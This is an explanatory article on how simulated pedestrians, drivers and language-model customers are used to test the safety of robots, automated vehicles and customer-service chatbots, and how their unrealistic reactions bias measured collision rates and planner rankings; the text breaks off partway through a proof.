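# Testing AI safety against simulated people who do not react like real ones

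## Why safety tests use simulated people

Developers usually test a robot, an automated vehicle or a chatbot in simulation before releasing it to the public, and they use programs to simulate the people it interacts with. One program simulates a pedestrian, another drives the car in the next lane, and a language model writes the messages of a customer with a complaint. Each of these programs is called a simulated counterpart, and the robot, vehicle or chatbot whose safety the developers want to measure is called the system under test. The measured rate of collisions or failures depends on both, so it can be too low or too high if the counterpart gives way, complains or explains itself differently from a person.

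Suppose a delivery robot is programmed to drive to its destination at walking pace and never brake or swerve for anyone. Its developers send it 500 times through a simulated crowd in which every pedestrian notices it and steps aside in time. Its collision rate is zero, but only because of how the developers programmed the pedestrians.

On a real pavement such a robot might do well for a while. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, describe walking alongside commercial delivery robots in two districts of Seoul, for a week in each. People consistently gave way, and the robots rarely did; they sounded a car horn or played a recorded voice asking to pass. But in the busier district most people walked fast and looked straight ahead, often while on the phone. Few noticed the knee-high robots, and near-collisions and last-moment dodges were frequent. CBS News' *Hundreds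 of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* describes both reactions. Josh Robertson, out walking with his family, "instinctively got out of its way", as everyone in the example's simulated crowd did. Anthony Jonas turned a corner, stumbled over a robot and needed stitches.

### Cost, repetition and risk

Serious incidents are rare, so measuring how often they happen takes a lot of driving. Two delivery robot companies, Coco and Serve, reported a handful of safety incidents in Chicago in 2025 over nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. If a handful means five, that is about one reported incident per 6,000 miles, or 1,200 hours of driving for one robot at its top speed of about 5 miles per hour.

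Simulating people is much cheaper than hiring them. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, Li and Garcke (2026) trained a robot in simulation for around 12 million steps of a quarter of a second each, or about 35 days of continuous movement among 20 people. Hiring 20 people for that long would be impractical. Physical experiments tend to have so few participants that they "barely constitute a crowd" (*Crowd against the machine*, 2021).

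Testing chatbots also takes many conversations. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, a widely used test for customer-service agents, which are chatbots that can also look up and change a customer's orders. To find badly worded tasks, they ran each of their 115 retail tasks more than 40 times, which meant over 4,600 conversations before the test was ready. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used real people as the customers, which took 451 participants to cover 165 tasks three times each.

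Simulation also lets developers repeat a situation. Two robot planners can face the same crowd from the same starting positions. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* that this is hard to arrange in the real world. A language model playing a customer will word its messages differently each time, but the underlying request stays the same. This allows Yao and colleagues to include, as one of their measures, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of several attempts at the same task, since a shop needs an agent that gets a refund right every time.

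Testing on real people can also put them at risk. Francis and colleagues describe large robot studies among ordinary passers-by as the most expensive kind and potentially dangerous. For experimental control programs with no safety layer to block unsafe moves, they recommend either simulation or a human monitor ready to stop the robot. Similarly, no responsible developer would use a real suicidal person to test whether a chatbot mishandles suicidal users.

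Regulators also accept simulation as part of the evidence. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and the virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

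### A robot and a pedestrian in a corridor

The simplest version of such a test has one robot and one pedestrian heading straight for each other. Li and Garcke's simulator supplies plausible figures. The robot is a disc with a radius of 0.2 metres, the person a disc of 0.3 metres, and both move at 1 metre per second. They start 6 metres apart, the limit of the robot's sensors. The clock advances in steps of a quarter of a second, and at each step the following happens:

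1. The simulator passes the person's position to the robot's planner, which returns a velocity.
2. The program that plays the pedestrian returns a velocity of its own. Its designers decide whether it receives the robot's position.
3. The simulator moves both discs accordingly.
4. The simulator checks for an ending. If the discs touch, the run is a collision; if the robot has reached its goal, a success; if time has run out (50 seconds in Li and Garcke's case), a timeout. Otherwise the cycle starts again.

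This is a closed-loop test, meaning that what the robot does at one step changes the situation it meets at the next. An open-loop test lacks this feedback. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds in nuPlan, a test for automated driving built on 1,282 hours of recorded traffic. In the open-loop version, the vehicle follows the path that a human driver took, whatever the planner proposes, so a bad plan cannot cause a crash. The score depends only on how close the proposal came to the human driver's path.

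In the corridor, the two discs get half a metre closer with each step. They touch when their centres are half a metre apart, so if nobody deviates, they collide at the eleventh step, after 2.75 seconds. To prevent this, the robot and the person must move apart sideways by a total of at least half a metre, or one of them must stop or back off to give the other time to get round. Francis and colleagues use the word "conflict" for a brief encounter in which a human and a robot would collide without intervention. The narrower sense that matters for a simulated pedestrian is an encounter that ends in a collision unless the person gives way.

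The simulated person's program therefore controls how fast and in what direction the person walks, whether they yield, how early and by how much. It can also control their attitude toward the robot. *HuNavSim* (2023), a pedestrian simulator, has settings for people who treat the robot as another pedestrian, stop and stare at it, flee from it or deliberately block its path. A "curious" pedestrian walks up to the robot and loses interest after 30 seconds.

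Designers can also use replay, which moves a simulated person along a recorded path whatever the system under test does. The path is authentic, but Francis and colleagues note that the motion stops being realistic as soon as the robot departs from what happened in the recording. A reactive counterpart responds to what the system does. In nuPlan's reactive tests, the other cars adjust their speed by a formula. This reduces what Karnchanachari and colleagues call false collisions, such as when a replayed car drives into the back of a vehicle that brakes sooner than the recorded driver did. Even these tests use replay for pedestrians and cyclists, the road users who are easiest to hurt, because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

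Some designers make the simulated pedestrians ignore the robot because they anticipated the problem with the delivery robot. *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a robot trained among people who react to it could learn to force everyone to yield and still score well. Li and Garcke make their pedestrians ignore the robot for much the same reason. This prevents that problem but creates another distortion, since a pedestrian who ignores the robot will walk into it even when it has stopped, and the simulator will count a collision that most real people would have avoided. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018) tested robots both with pedestrians who ignored them and with pedestrians who reacted to them, with 500 runs each, and described the setting where people and robots react to each other as more realistic.

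A collision rate needs a stated denominator. If 10 of 500 runs end in a collision, the rate per run is 2%. If the robot also meets an average of eight people at close quarters in each run, the rate per encounter is 0.25%. Both figures are correct, but they should not be compared with each other. It also helps to know what happened in the runs without a collision, because a robot that never moves will avoid every collision if the simulated pedestrians walk around obstacles.

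### A customer played by a language model

Tests of conversational agents use the same loop, but the failures are more likely to be wrong refunds or broken rules than injuries. Mei Davis, a simulated customer in τ-bench, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Her instructions are to mention the two requests together. If only one is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

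A language model receives this instruction, which the agent never sees, and writes Davis's opening message. The agent, which has the shop's written policy and a set of software tools, looks up the order and replies. The language model then receives the whole conversation, but not the agent's look-ups, and writes Davis's next message. This continues until the language model produces a stop signal. A checking program then compares the shop's database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64, the savings from the return and the exchange. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so in the correct state the water bottle is being returned and nothing else has changed. The agent scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score 1 and still break the rules, for example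 by processing the return without asking Davis to confirm.

Here the language model playing the customer controls what the customer says and when, and the timing alone can decide the score. Suppose the model overlooked the instruction to mention both requests together and asked for the exchange first. An agent that promptly carried it out would use up the order's single change. When the customer then brought up the water bottle, the agent could no longer reach the correct final state, even though neither the agent nor the policy had changed.

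The counterpart also controls how the customer responds to the agent's mistakes. If the agent quotes the wrong saving, it has a chance to correct the error if the customer objects, but not if the customer says thank you and leaves. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers tended to quietly change their approach where real ones pushed back. *J-tau* (2026) describes a later τ-bench domain, technical support for mobile phones, in which the customer also has tools and the agent must talk the customer through using them. The customer's actions therefore matter as well as its words.

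### Three questions about a simulated person

Realism is how closely a counterpart's behaviour matches recorded human behaviour. Researchers can compare walking speeds and paths, or the length and politeness of messages. Replay does very well on realism because the path came from a person, although recordings usually keep only positions on the ground, not posture.

One test of a simulated person is whether it responds to the system under test as a human would. A replayed pedestrian fails because it does not respond at all. Simulated people that do react are harder to judge, because recordings of people among other people may be a poor guide to how people behave around the system. In Seoul, Cheon and Shin saw pedestrians keep their distance from one another but walk up to robots and fiddle with their antennas. Francis and colleagues reported in 2023 that many researchers thought the field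 lacked a good enough model of how people react to robots.

The sim-to-real gap, a term that Zhou and colleagues borrowed from robotics, is the difference between a result measured in simulation and the same result measured with real people. How much unrealistic simulated people widen the gap depends on the system under test. A robot that always keeps two metres away from everybody, retreating if necessary, would hit no one whether the simulated pedestrians were lifelike or very crude. The delivery robot that never brakes avoids collisions only if pedestrians get out of its way, so its result depends on how they are simulated. More humanlike reactions also don't guarantee a more accurate score. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of simulated customers, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 responded to an agent's errors more like a person than the older GPT-4o did, but agents' success rates with GPT-4o were closer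 to their success rates with real customers.

Part of the gap may have causes other than the simulated people. In the simulator that Li and Garcke started from, the robot could leave the marked area and go round the crowd, and it did so in about a fifth of their own method's successful runs. In March 2026 two delivery robots in Chicago drove into glass bus shelters, partly because their sensors had trouble detecting the glass, a problem that more realistic simulated pedestrians would not have fixed. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Vijay Kumar, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, compared such failures to the "edge cases" that simulators have not yet modelled. To show that simulated people cause a gap, researchers have to swap them for real people and keep everything else the same. Zhou and colleagues could do that, changing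 the customer but not the agent, the tasks or the scoring. It is harder on a pavement, where the light, the weather and the ground change along with the people.

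## How simulated pedestrians decide where to walk

At every step of the corridor test, a program sets the pedestrian's velocity. Three methods are common. Replay copies the movement from a recording. The social force model treats the pedestrian as a particle pulled toward its goal and pushed away by its neighbours. Under ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), the pedestrian makes half of the smallest change in velocity that would prevent a collision and leaves the other half to whoever is approaching. *HuNavSim* uses the social force model for its pedestrians, and *Crowd-Robot Interaction* uses ORCA. Nobody designed these methods to describe a person meeting a robot, and each produces its own errors when a robot is present.

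### Replay

Replay uses recorded pedestrian paths, so it needs no theory of how people walk. For nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues recorded pedestrians from cars whose drivers were told to drive naturally and safely, then used software to turn the sensor data into paths. On hand-labelled test scenes, the software detected short vehicles better than pedestrians, with F1 scores (which penalise both missed and imaginary objects) of 86 and 75 out of 100. A few pedestrians and cyclists in the data move at unrealistically high speeds, possibly because of labelling errors.

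A replayed pedestrian doesn't react to the system under test, but the person in the recording may well have reacted to the human driver whom that system replaces. Suppose a recorded driver approached a crossing 40 metres away at 10 metres per second and passed it after 4 seconds. A pedestrian at the kerb waited for the car and stepped out after 5 seconds. If a more cautious planner approaches at 8 metres per second instead, it reaches the crossing after 5 seconds, just as the replayed pedestrian steps out. A real pedestrian who had waited for the faster car would probably have waited for the slower one too, or crossed well ahead of it. The planner can still prevent the collision by braking, but the danger arose only because it drove more slowly than the recorded driver.

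Replay can also be too lenient. If the recorded driver cut in close and the pedestrian jumped back, the replayed pedestrian jumps back at the same moment, so a planner that copies the bad manoeuvre passes every time. A replayed pedestrian also never reacts to the automated vehicle, for example by stepping off the kerb because the vehicle has slowed down and seems to be giving way.

The scoring in nuPlan excludes some unfair collisions. A planner loses no points if another road user runs into its vehicle while the vehicle is standing still. But if the vehicle hits a pedestrian in front of it, the planner scores zero for the whole scenario. That rule would apply to the pedestrian at the crossing.

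Karnchanachari and colleagues replayed recorded pedestrians because pedestrians are uncooperative, which is a fair reason to avoid writing a bad formula. But replay is also a model, and a rather extreme one, because it assumes that pedestrians never react. How much this matters depends on how long the test runs. *Specification of a Microscopic Pedestrian Model by Evolutionary Adjustment* (Johansson, Helbing and Shukla, 2008) uses replay in a way that largely avoids the problem. It simulates one pedestrian for 1.5 seconds while everyone else follows their recorded paths, compares the result with where the real person went, and starts again with someone else. The simulated pedestrian cannot stray very far from the recording in 1.5 seconds, but a planner can in a test that lasts as long as a street crossing.

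### The social force model

Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, took up an idea of the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who held that "social fields" guide changes in people's behaviour. They wrote the idea down as an equation of motion. In the simplest later form, with one neighbour, it reads:

acceleration = (v₀ − v)/τ + (A/m) · exp(−g/B)

The first term pulls the pedestrian towards the desired velocity v₀, where v is the actual velocity and τ is the time the pedestrian takes to correct most of a deviation. The second term pushes the pedestrian straight away from the neighbour. It depends on the gap g between the two bodies, the strength A, the pedestrian's mass m and the range B, the distance over which the push shrinks to about 37% of its value. Each further neighbour and each wall adds another push. A designer can add a robot to the simulation as one more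 neighbour. The pedestrian then always notices the robot and reacts to it as to a person of the same size.

The best-known parameters come from a study of stampedes, *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic* (Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, 2000). It sets A to 2,000 newtons, B to 0.08 metres, τ to half a second and m to 80 kilograms, the mass assumed for an average soccer fan. With these values, the push at a gap of half a metre is 25 · exp(−6.25), or about 0.05 metres per second squared. At 0.2 metres it is about 2 metres per second squared. In the corridor, the robot and the pedestrian approach each other at a combined 2 metres per second, so they are half a metre apart a quarter of a second before contact. The simulated pedestrian therefore walks on almost undisturbed until then, whereas most people would have stepped aside much earlier.

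Whether this late reaction prevents a collision depends on the robot's motion. If the robot has stopped, the pedestrian ends up standing about 0.2 metres in front of it, where the push balances the pull of the goal (1 metre per second divided by half a second, or 2 metres per second squared). If the robot keeps coming exactly head-on at 1 metre per second, the pedestrian fails to stop in time. Added up over the whole approach, the push is A · B/m, or 2 metres squared per second squared. This equals half the square of the closing speed of 2 metres per second, so the push would be just enough if the goal did not keep pulling the pedestrian forward. Solving the equation with both terms gives a collision at roughly 0.6 metres per second.

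Two discs will rarely meet exactly head-on, and any offset makes part of the push between them sideways. That part is small when the offset is small, because the push acts along the line between their centres. With an offset of 5 centimetres and the bodies in the corridor 0.2 metres apart, only about 7% of the push is sideways. The formula also doesn't account for which way the pedestrian is facing, so a robot coming up from behind pushes the pedestrian as hard as one in plain view.

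In other versions of the model, pedestrians repel each other from much farther away. Helbing and Molnár's original extends the repulsion ahead of each walker by the distance the walker will cover in 2 seconds. For someone approaching at 1 metre per second, the push is about 0.2 metres per second squared when the two centres are 2.5 metres apart, and 1.4 at 2.2 metres. Johansson and colleagues fitted the parameters to overhead video of pedestrians in Budapest and Stuttgart. For the version in which repulsion depends only on distance, they found a strength of 0.42 metres per second squared (after dividing by mass) and a range of 1.65 metres, about 20 times the range in the stampede study. The table shows the push, in metres per second squared, that each set of parameters gives for someone straight ahead.

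| Gap between the bodies | Helbing and colleagues | Johansson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | practically 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 m | 0.0001 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 m | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 m | 2.1 | 0.37 |

The pedestrian in the right-hand column reacts earlier but never strongly. The push cannot exceed 0.42, while the goal pulls a stationary pedestrian forward at 2 (if τ is again half a second). If this pedestrian were heading straight for a parked robot, they would slow to about 0.8 metres per second and walk into it. So "the social force model" can mean a pedestrian who reacts at the last moment or one who drifts aside early but doesn't stop. If a test report gives only the model's name, readers can't tell which kind of pedestrian the robot met.

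The recordings only partly settle this. Johansson and colleagues measured how far each simulated pedestrian ended up from the real one after 1.5 seconds, as a share of the distance the real person had walked. The error was 0.66 if they assumed that everyone kept going at the same velocity. A version in which the push between people depends only on distance reduced it only to 0.60, while one in which the push also depends on how fast they are approaching each other reached 0.39. For each video, many combinations of strength and range did almost equally well. The errors are also averages over only the middle 30% of cases, because the researchers wanted to exclude "untypical, unreasonable, or exceptional pedestrian behaviors". That makes sense for predicting the flow through a shopping mall, but the exceptional pedestrians are among the most important ones for a safety test.

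There is also some evidence that distance is the wrong quantity to use. *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions* (Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy, 2014) analysed about 1,500 recorded paths from open-air scenes and from crowds passing through bottlenecks. People walking side by side stayed close together without any sign of avoidance, while people on a collision course changed direction when they were still far apart. The time to collision, which is the time until two people would touch if neither changed velocity, could account for both. The strength of the avoidance fell with the square of this time, and the paper estimated that it reached about 3 seconds ahead, or a gap of 6 metres in the corridor. Simulated crowds using the 2000 model's distance-based force did not show this pattern.

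Cristín, Méndez and Campos (2019), in *General scaling in bidirectional flows of self-avoiding agents*, objected to inferring a law of behaviour from such patterns. They simulated streams of agents walking in opposite directions under different avoidance rules and found the same mathematical relation with each rule. A crowd can therefore show the relation without its members following it, so the exact formula is in doubt. The objection applies less to the simpler observation that pedestrians at the same distance behave differently depending on how fast they are approaching each other. That observation comes directly from the recordings, and a push that depends only on distance cannot reproduce it.

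### ORCA

In 2011, Jur van den Berg and colleagues published ORCA, a method that lets many robots share a space without colliding or sending each other messages. Each robot needs to know only the positions, sizes and velocities of the others. Designers of crowd simulations then adopted ORCA for pedestrians.

The calculation starts with the velocity obstacle, the set of relative velocities that lead to a collision within a chosen time horizon T. If the other agent is at position p relative to the pedestrian and their radii add up to R, a relative velocity w belongs to the set when the distance |p − w·t| is smaller than R at some time t between 0 and T. On a chart of velocities, the set is a cone that opens towards the other agent. Its tip is missing because a very slow approach does not lead to a collision within the horizon.

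If the current relative velocity lies inside the cone, the program looks for the nearest point on the edge. The change needed to get there is called u. The pedestrian takes responsibility for half of it and may choose any new velocity v′ for which

(v′ − v − u/2) · n ≥ 0

where v is the pedestrian's current velocity and n is the direction that points straight out of the cone at the nearest point. In a chart of velocities, this rules out everything on one side of a straight line and leaves a half-plane. Every other agent in range adds its own line. From the velocities that remain, the pedestrian picks the one closest to the velocity it would have liked.

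Two agents, each with a radius of 0.3 metres, start 4 metres apart and walk straight at each other at 1 metre per second, with a horizon of 4 seconds. Their relative velocity is 2 metres per second and lies on the axis of the cone. The sine of the angle between the axis and the edge is 0.6/4, or 0.15, so the nearest edge is 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 metres per second away, almost directly to the side. Avoiding the collision by slowing down would take a change of 1.15 metres per second. Each agent makes half of the smaller change, 0.15 metres per second, and they pass with their bodies just touching. To leave some space between them, a designer has to enter slightly larger radii.

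Now suppose that one of the two is a robot that does nothing to avoid the collision. The pedestrian still changes its velocity by only 0.15 metres per second. With no further change, the two centres would pass about 0.3 metres apart, and they would collide because they need 0.6. But at each later step the pedestrian repeats the calculation and makes half of the change still needed. With steps of a quarter of a second, its sideways speed rises from 0.15 to 0.36 metres per second. By the time they meet, the pedestrian has moved 0.59 metres aside and the discs overlap by about two millimetres. That counts as a collision, but they would pass without touching if the pedestrian used radii one centimetre larger in its calculation.

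So the equal split holds only as long as both sides keep to it. If a robot never gives way, an ORCA pedestrian does nearly all the avoiding, with at most a small delay. That is not absurd in itself, since people consistently gave way to the robots that Cheon and Shin followed in Seoul. But no real pedestrian is as reliable as the simulated one, which always has the robot's exact position and velocity from 4 metres away and corrects its course four times a second. A robot that never gives way therefore looks safe in simulation if the pedestrian has enough warning.

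With little warning, the half share can have the opposite effect. If the robot comes round a corner with its centre only 1.5 metres from the pedestrian's, the two touch after 0.45 seconds. The pedestrian has time for two corrections, each making half of the change still needed to avoid a collision. A real person who realised that the robot was not going to move aside might jump out of the way at once.

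### What the three rules leave out

A social force or ORCA pedestrian perceives everything within range, but real pedestrians often don't. In the field study *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), most passers-by walked past the robot without noticing it for much of the time, especially at the sites where commuters were hurrying. *The indirect effects of smartphone addiction on accidental injuries* cites studies in which 15–35% of pedestrians used a smartphone while walking or crossing a road. Neither finding gives the share of people who would walk into a robot, since many phone users look up in time. A designer can easily make some fraction of the simulated pedestrians ignore the robot, but it is hard to know what fraction to choose and how long each pedestrian should stay unaware.

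Replay has an advantage here because the recordings include people who were looking at their phones. But a recorded person who looked up when a car sounded its horn will look up at the same moment in the simulation, whether or not anything is there.

Some people notice the robot and come closer. In the quieter of Cheon and Shin's two districts, passers-by stopped to watch the robots, and some opened the lids of food compartments while a robot was parked outside a restaurant. Office workers tended to see the robots as a nuisance and ignore them on the way to lunch, but some patted them on the way back. Helbing and Molnár's original equation could represent such interest with a term that draws pedestrians towards friends, street artists or shop windows and usually fades with time. The two left this term out of their simulations for simplicity. Applying it to robots would require measuring how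 strongly a robot attracts people and when.

A person can also see the robot clearly and still misunderstand it. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed two kinds of cleaning robot for six hours in a large European airport. In one scene, a robot stopped in the path of a couple and of a mother with a child. If it had kept moving, it would probably have been out of the way before they arrived. All four people stopped too, because they could not tell whether the robot was letting them pass or was stuck. After a few seconds they started to walk round it, but almost immediately the robot moved into the path of the mother and child. The mother had to pull the child along, nearly at a run, to get past. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, a term from earlier work on self-driving cars.

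An ORCA pedestrian would not have been confused, because the program treats a stationary robot as an object with zero velocity and steers the pedestrian around it. If the robot starts to move, the program uses its new velocity at the next step. The simulated pedestrian doesn't have to guess what the robot intends, so it never hesitates or guesses wrong. The robots in the airport did not physically collide with people, so a collision count would have missed the confusion. With a faster or heavier robot, the same misunderstanding could injure someone.

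Simulations can also leave out how people like the mother and child walk together. According to *The walking behaviour of pedestrian social groups* (2010), which analysed about 1,500 groups, up to 70% of the people in a crowd walk with somebody else. They like to walk side by side, and when it gets crowded they bend the line into a V so that they can keep talking. Yet researchers long modelled crowds as if everyone were alone, according to the review *Social groups in pedestrian crowds* (2021), although work on groups had grown in the decade before it. Without an extra rule to keep them together, a simulated parent and child will pass a robot on different sides if that is the smaller change for each of them. A real parent might stop, or cut across in front of the robot to reach the child. Queues cause similar difficulties. Brown and colleagues filmed a robot that headed for the gap between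 the first and second person waiting at a café. The people stepped apart to let it through, but it stopped, turned its wheel one way and then the other, and finally went round them.

Some people also test how a robot reacts when they misbehave. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a small humanoid robot and a human each offered things to passers-by. In all, 388 people ignored the robot and 17 ignored the human, though some may not have heard the robot or realised that it was talking to them. Several others stole from the robot or handled it aggressively. When it asked them to stop, some did, but others laughed and carried on, in some cases until the experimenter stepped in. Nobody treated the human that way. Brown and colleagues mention earlier observations of children who found they could play with a robot's sensors. Such a child approaches the robot because it reacts, whereas a simulated child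 driven by a purely repulsive force would move away.

Most of these omissions make the simulated pedestrian easier for a robot to deal with than a real one. But pedestrians are harder to deal with when they react late, as they do under the stampede parameters, or don't change course, as when their movements are replayed from a recording. So the name of the rule alone isn't enough to tell whether a measured collision rate is too high or too low.

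### The purposes behind the models

*Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (Helbing and Johansson, 2013) explains that a crowd simulation does not need to predict whether a particular person will turn right at the next corner, only what percentage of people will, because the uncertainty about individuals averages out. The social force model has done well by that standard. In its simulations, as in real crowds, people walking in opposite directions form lanes, and the flow through a narrow door switches back and forth between the two sides, although the program has no explicit rule for either effect.

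The stampede parameters also served a limited purpose, which was to help find out why exits clog and how to prevent it. For that, it hardly matters whether a pedestrian starts to swerve 2 metres or half a metre before meeting someone. Helbing and colleagues could not find suitable data on real escape panics, so they chose values that matched the distances people normally keep and the measured flow through a one-metre door, 0.73 people per second. Apart from body size, they made every simulated person the same, partly to keep the number of parameters small.

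Differences between individual pedestrians matter a great deal for a robot's collision rate, because they don't average out as they do in crowd flow. Suppose 2 in 100 people fail to notice what is in front of them. The number of people who get through a station exit per minute will barely change. But if the other 98 always step aside, those 2 account for all the collisions of a robot that doesn't give way. Johansson and colleagues advised caution in applying measurements from one place to another, and listed age, disability, luggage, alcohol, cultural habits and mobile phone use among the things that may differ.

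In ORCA, each agent makes half of the change in velocity needed to avoid a collision. If every agent runs the same program and has room to move, none of them will collide before the time horizon runs out. This guarantee is useful for a fleet of warehouse robots, but it doesn't cover an encounter between a person, who has never agreed to the rule, and a robot, when the test should establish whether the robot will give way.

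Helbing and Molnár distinguished simple or standard situations, in which people react automatically and predictably, from complex or new ones, in which people weigh up alternatives and a modeller can at best give probabilities. They put walking among other pedestrians, which their model describes, in the first category. Someone's first encounter with a delivery robot seems to belong in the second, but later encounters may not. Cheon and Shin chose districts where robots had been operating for more than a year, and the people who spent their working days on those streets no longer paid much attention to them. A model of automatic reactions might eventually work for these people, if somebody fits it to recordings of people around robots. It might not work for visitors seeing a robot for the first time.

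## How a wrong reaction distorts a measured collision rate

For a robot to hit a pedestrian, two things usually have to go wrong. The robot causes a conflict, and the pedestrian fails to give way in time. Some conflicts are much easier to escape than others, so it makes sense to count them by type, for example slow approaches in plain view and sudden appearances from behind a corner. With these two types, the collision rate per encounter is

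collision rate = c₁ · (1 − a₁) + c₂ · (1 − a₂)

Here c₁ is the share of encounters in which the robot causes a conflict in plain view, and a₁ is the chance that the person then avoids the collision. The symbols c₂ and a₂ stand for the same quantities in sudden conflicts. Each additional type of conflict adds another product to the sum.

A simulated person has some chance of avoiding a collision in each type of conflict. The measured collision rate is too low if that chance is higher than a real person's, and too high if it is lower. Replay sets the chance to zero, apart from lucky coincidences, so a test with replay effectively measures how often the robot causes conflicts. A perfectly cooperative pedestrian sets it close to one, so the measured rate is close to zero however many conflicts there are. This is why the delivery robot that never brakes completed 500 runs without a collision.

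People avoid most collisions, so a small error in how often simulated people avoid them can cause a large relative error in the measured collision rate. If real people escape 97% of conflicts and simulated people escape 99%, the simulated people will have a third as many collisions as real people would have.

Simulated drivers can be too good at avoiding collisions. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car ahead, and in its basic form it reacts without delay. Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, simulated IDM drivers behind a braking car and found no contacts with the default settings. The same study used 745,540 snapshots of one car following another on an expressway in Nanjing to calculate what would happen if the car in front braked hard and the driver behind carried on for a second before braking equally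 hard. The cars would have touched in 14.7% of the snapshots. This is not a real collision rate, since drivers often see trouble coming, and the IDM simulations covered different situations. But the contrast suggests that the measured collision rate can depend heavily on whether a simulated driver needs time to react.

Replay errs in the other direction and overstates the collision rate. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenarios, built from the nuPlan recordings, in which the automated vehicle departs from the human driver's path. The researchers checked by hand that the surrounding vehicles could avoid a collision by behaving reasonably. Under replay, the automated vehicle was in at least one collision in 83% of the scenarios. On average, 0.98 surrounding vehicles per scenario hit it and were at fault, compared with about 0.14 when the best learned simulators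 controlled them. The researchers chose scenarios that call for a reaction, so replay will distort the collision rate less in ordinary traffic. Nobody knows how many of these collisions human drivers would have had, so 0.14 may itself be too high.

The formula also hides the fact that the simulated person, and not only the robot, can cause a conflict, as the replayed pedestrian did by stepping out in front of the slower car.

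### A ranking that reverses

Developers often care less about the exact collision rate than about which of two planners is safer. A wrong reaction can mislead them about this too. The numbers in the following example are all invented.

Planner A drives slowly towards people in plain view and relies on them to step aside. In 1,000 encounters it causes 100 conflicts, and people avoid a collision in 97% of them. Planner B keeps its distance but takes blind corners too fast. It causes 20 conflicts in 1,000 encounters, but they are sudden, and people avoid a collision in only half of them.

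| Collisions per 1,000 encounters | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| With replay | 100 | 20 |
| With perfectly cooperative pedestrians | 0 | 0 |
| With pedestrians who escape 89% of all conflicts | 11 | 2 |
| With real people | 3 | 10 |

Planner B looks five times as safe as planner A when tested with replay, but among real people it would have more than three times as many collisions as A. When the simulated pedestrians cooperate perfectly, the two planners look equally safe.

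The simulated pedestrians who escape 89% of conflicts match the average for real people, who escape 107 of the 120 conflicts that the two planners cause between them. They also produce the right total number of collisions, 13. But they make the wrong planner look safer, because they are equally good at escaping sudden and visible conflicts. Planner A causes five times as many conflicts as the other planner, so it is safer only if people's failure rate in sudden conflicts is more than five times their rate in visible ones. In the example, it is about 17 times as high. A designer who wants the right ranking has to get this ratio roughly right, but any single avoidance rate sets it to one.

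The ranking of two planners can reverse only if they cause different kinds of conflict. If developers adjust a planner to cause fewer conflicts of every type, the new version will rank above the old one in tests with any simulated pedestrian who sometimes fails to escape. Simulation is therefore more trustworthy for comparing similar planners than for choosing between a pushy one and a hasty one. Running the same planners against several kinds of simulated traffic can show whether their ranking depends on the kind used.

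The same reasoning applies to chatbots, because customers notice some of an agent's mistakes much more easily than others. A customer will usually spot a wrong delivery address but may not know that the agent has overlooked a discount.

### Small errors at every step

Measures of realism usually average over everything a simulated person does, and most of that has nothing to do with avoiding collisions. If a pedestrian spends ten seconds of an hour-long recording in conflicts, that is about 0.3% of the recording. A model could get all ten seconds wrong and still match the recording almost perfectly.

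Zhang and colleagues compared traffic simulators by first letting each one control every vehicle, including the automated one, and measuring how closely the result followed the recording. The simulator CTG was off by 1.9 metres on average, and MTR by 2.5 metres. But when the automated vehicle followed a different path that the simulator did not control, CTG's vehicles ran into it 0.62 times per scenario and MTR's only 0.15 times. Realism still mattered, since the three simulators that kept closest to the recordings also had the fewest of these collisions, but even their vehicles collided with the automated vehicle more than ten times as often when the simulator did not control it. A simulator can coordinate the vehicles when it controls all of them, but not when a separate planner drives one.

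A theorem guarantees the right collision rate if a simulated person is realistic enough at every step, but it requires extraordinary accuracy. The theorem uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sets of probabilities give to any event. If a real pedestrian would stop with a probability of 30% and a simulated one with a probability of 28%, and both would otherwise walk on, the distance is 0.02.

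Suppose this distance is never more than ε, whatever the situation, and that a run has T steps. The argument goes as follows:

1. Imagine a real and a simulated encounter running side by side, with the same robot and the same starting positions.
2. At each step, it is possible to pair the two people's random choices so that they do exactly the same thing with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
3. As long as they have always done the same thing, the robot has reacted in the same way too, and the two encounters are identical.
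4. After T steps they are still identical with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. The probabilities of a collision can therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is never more than Tε.

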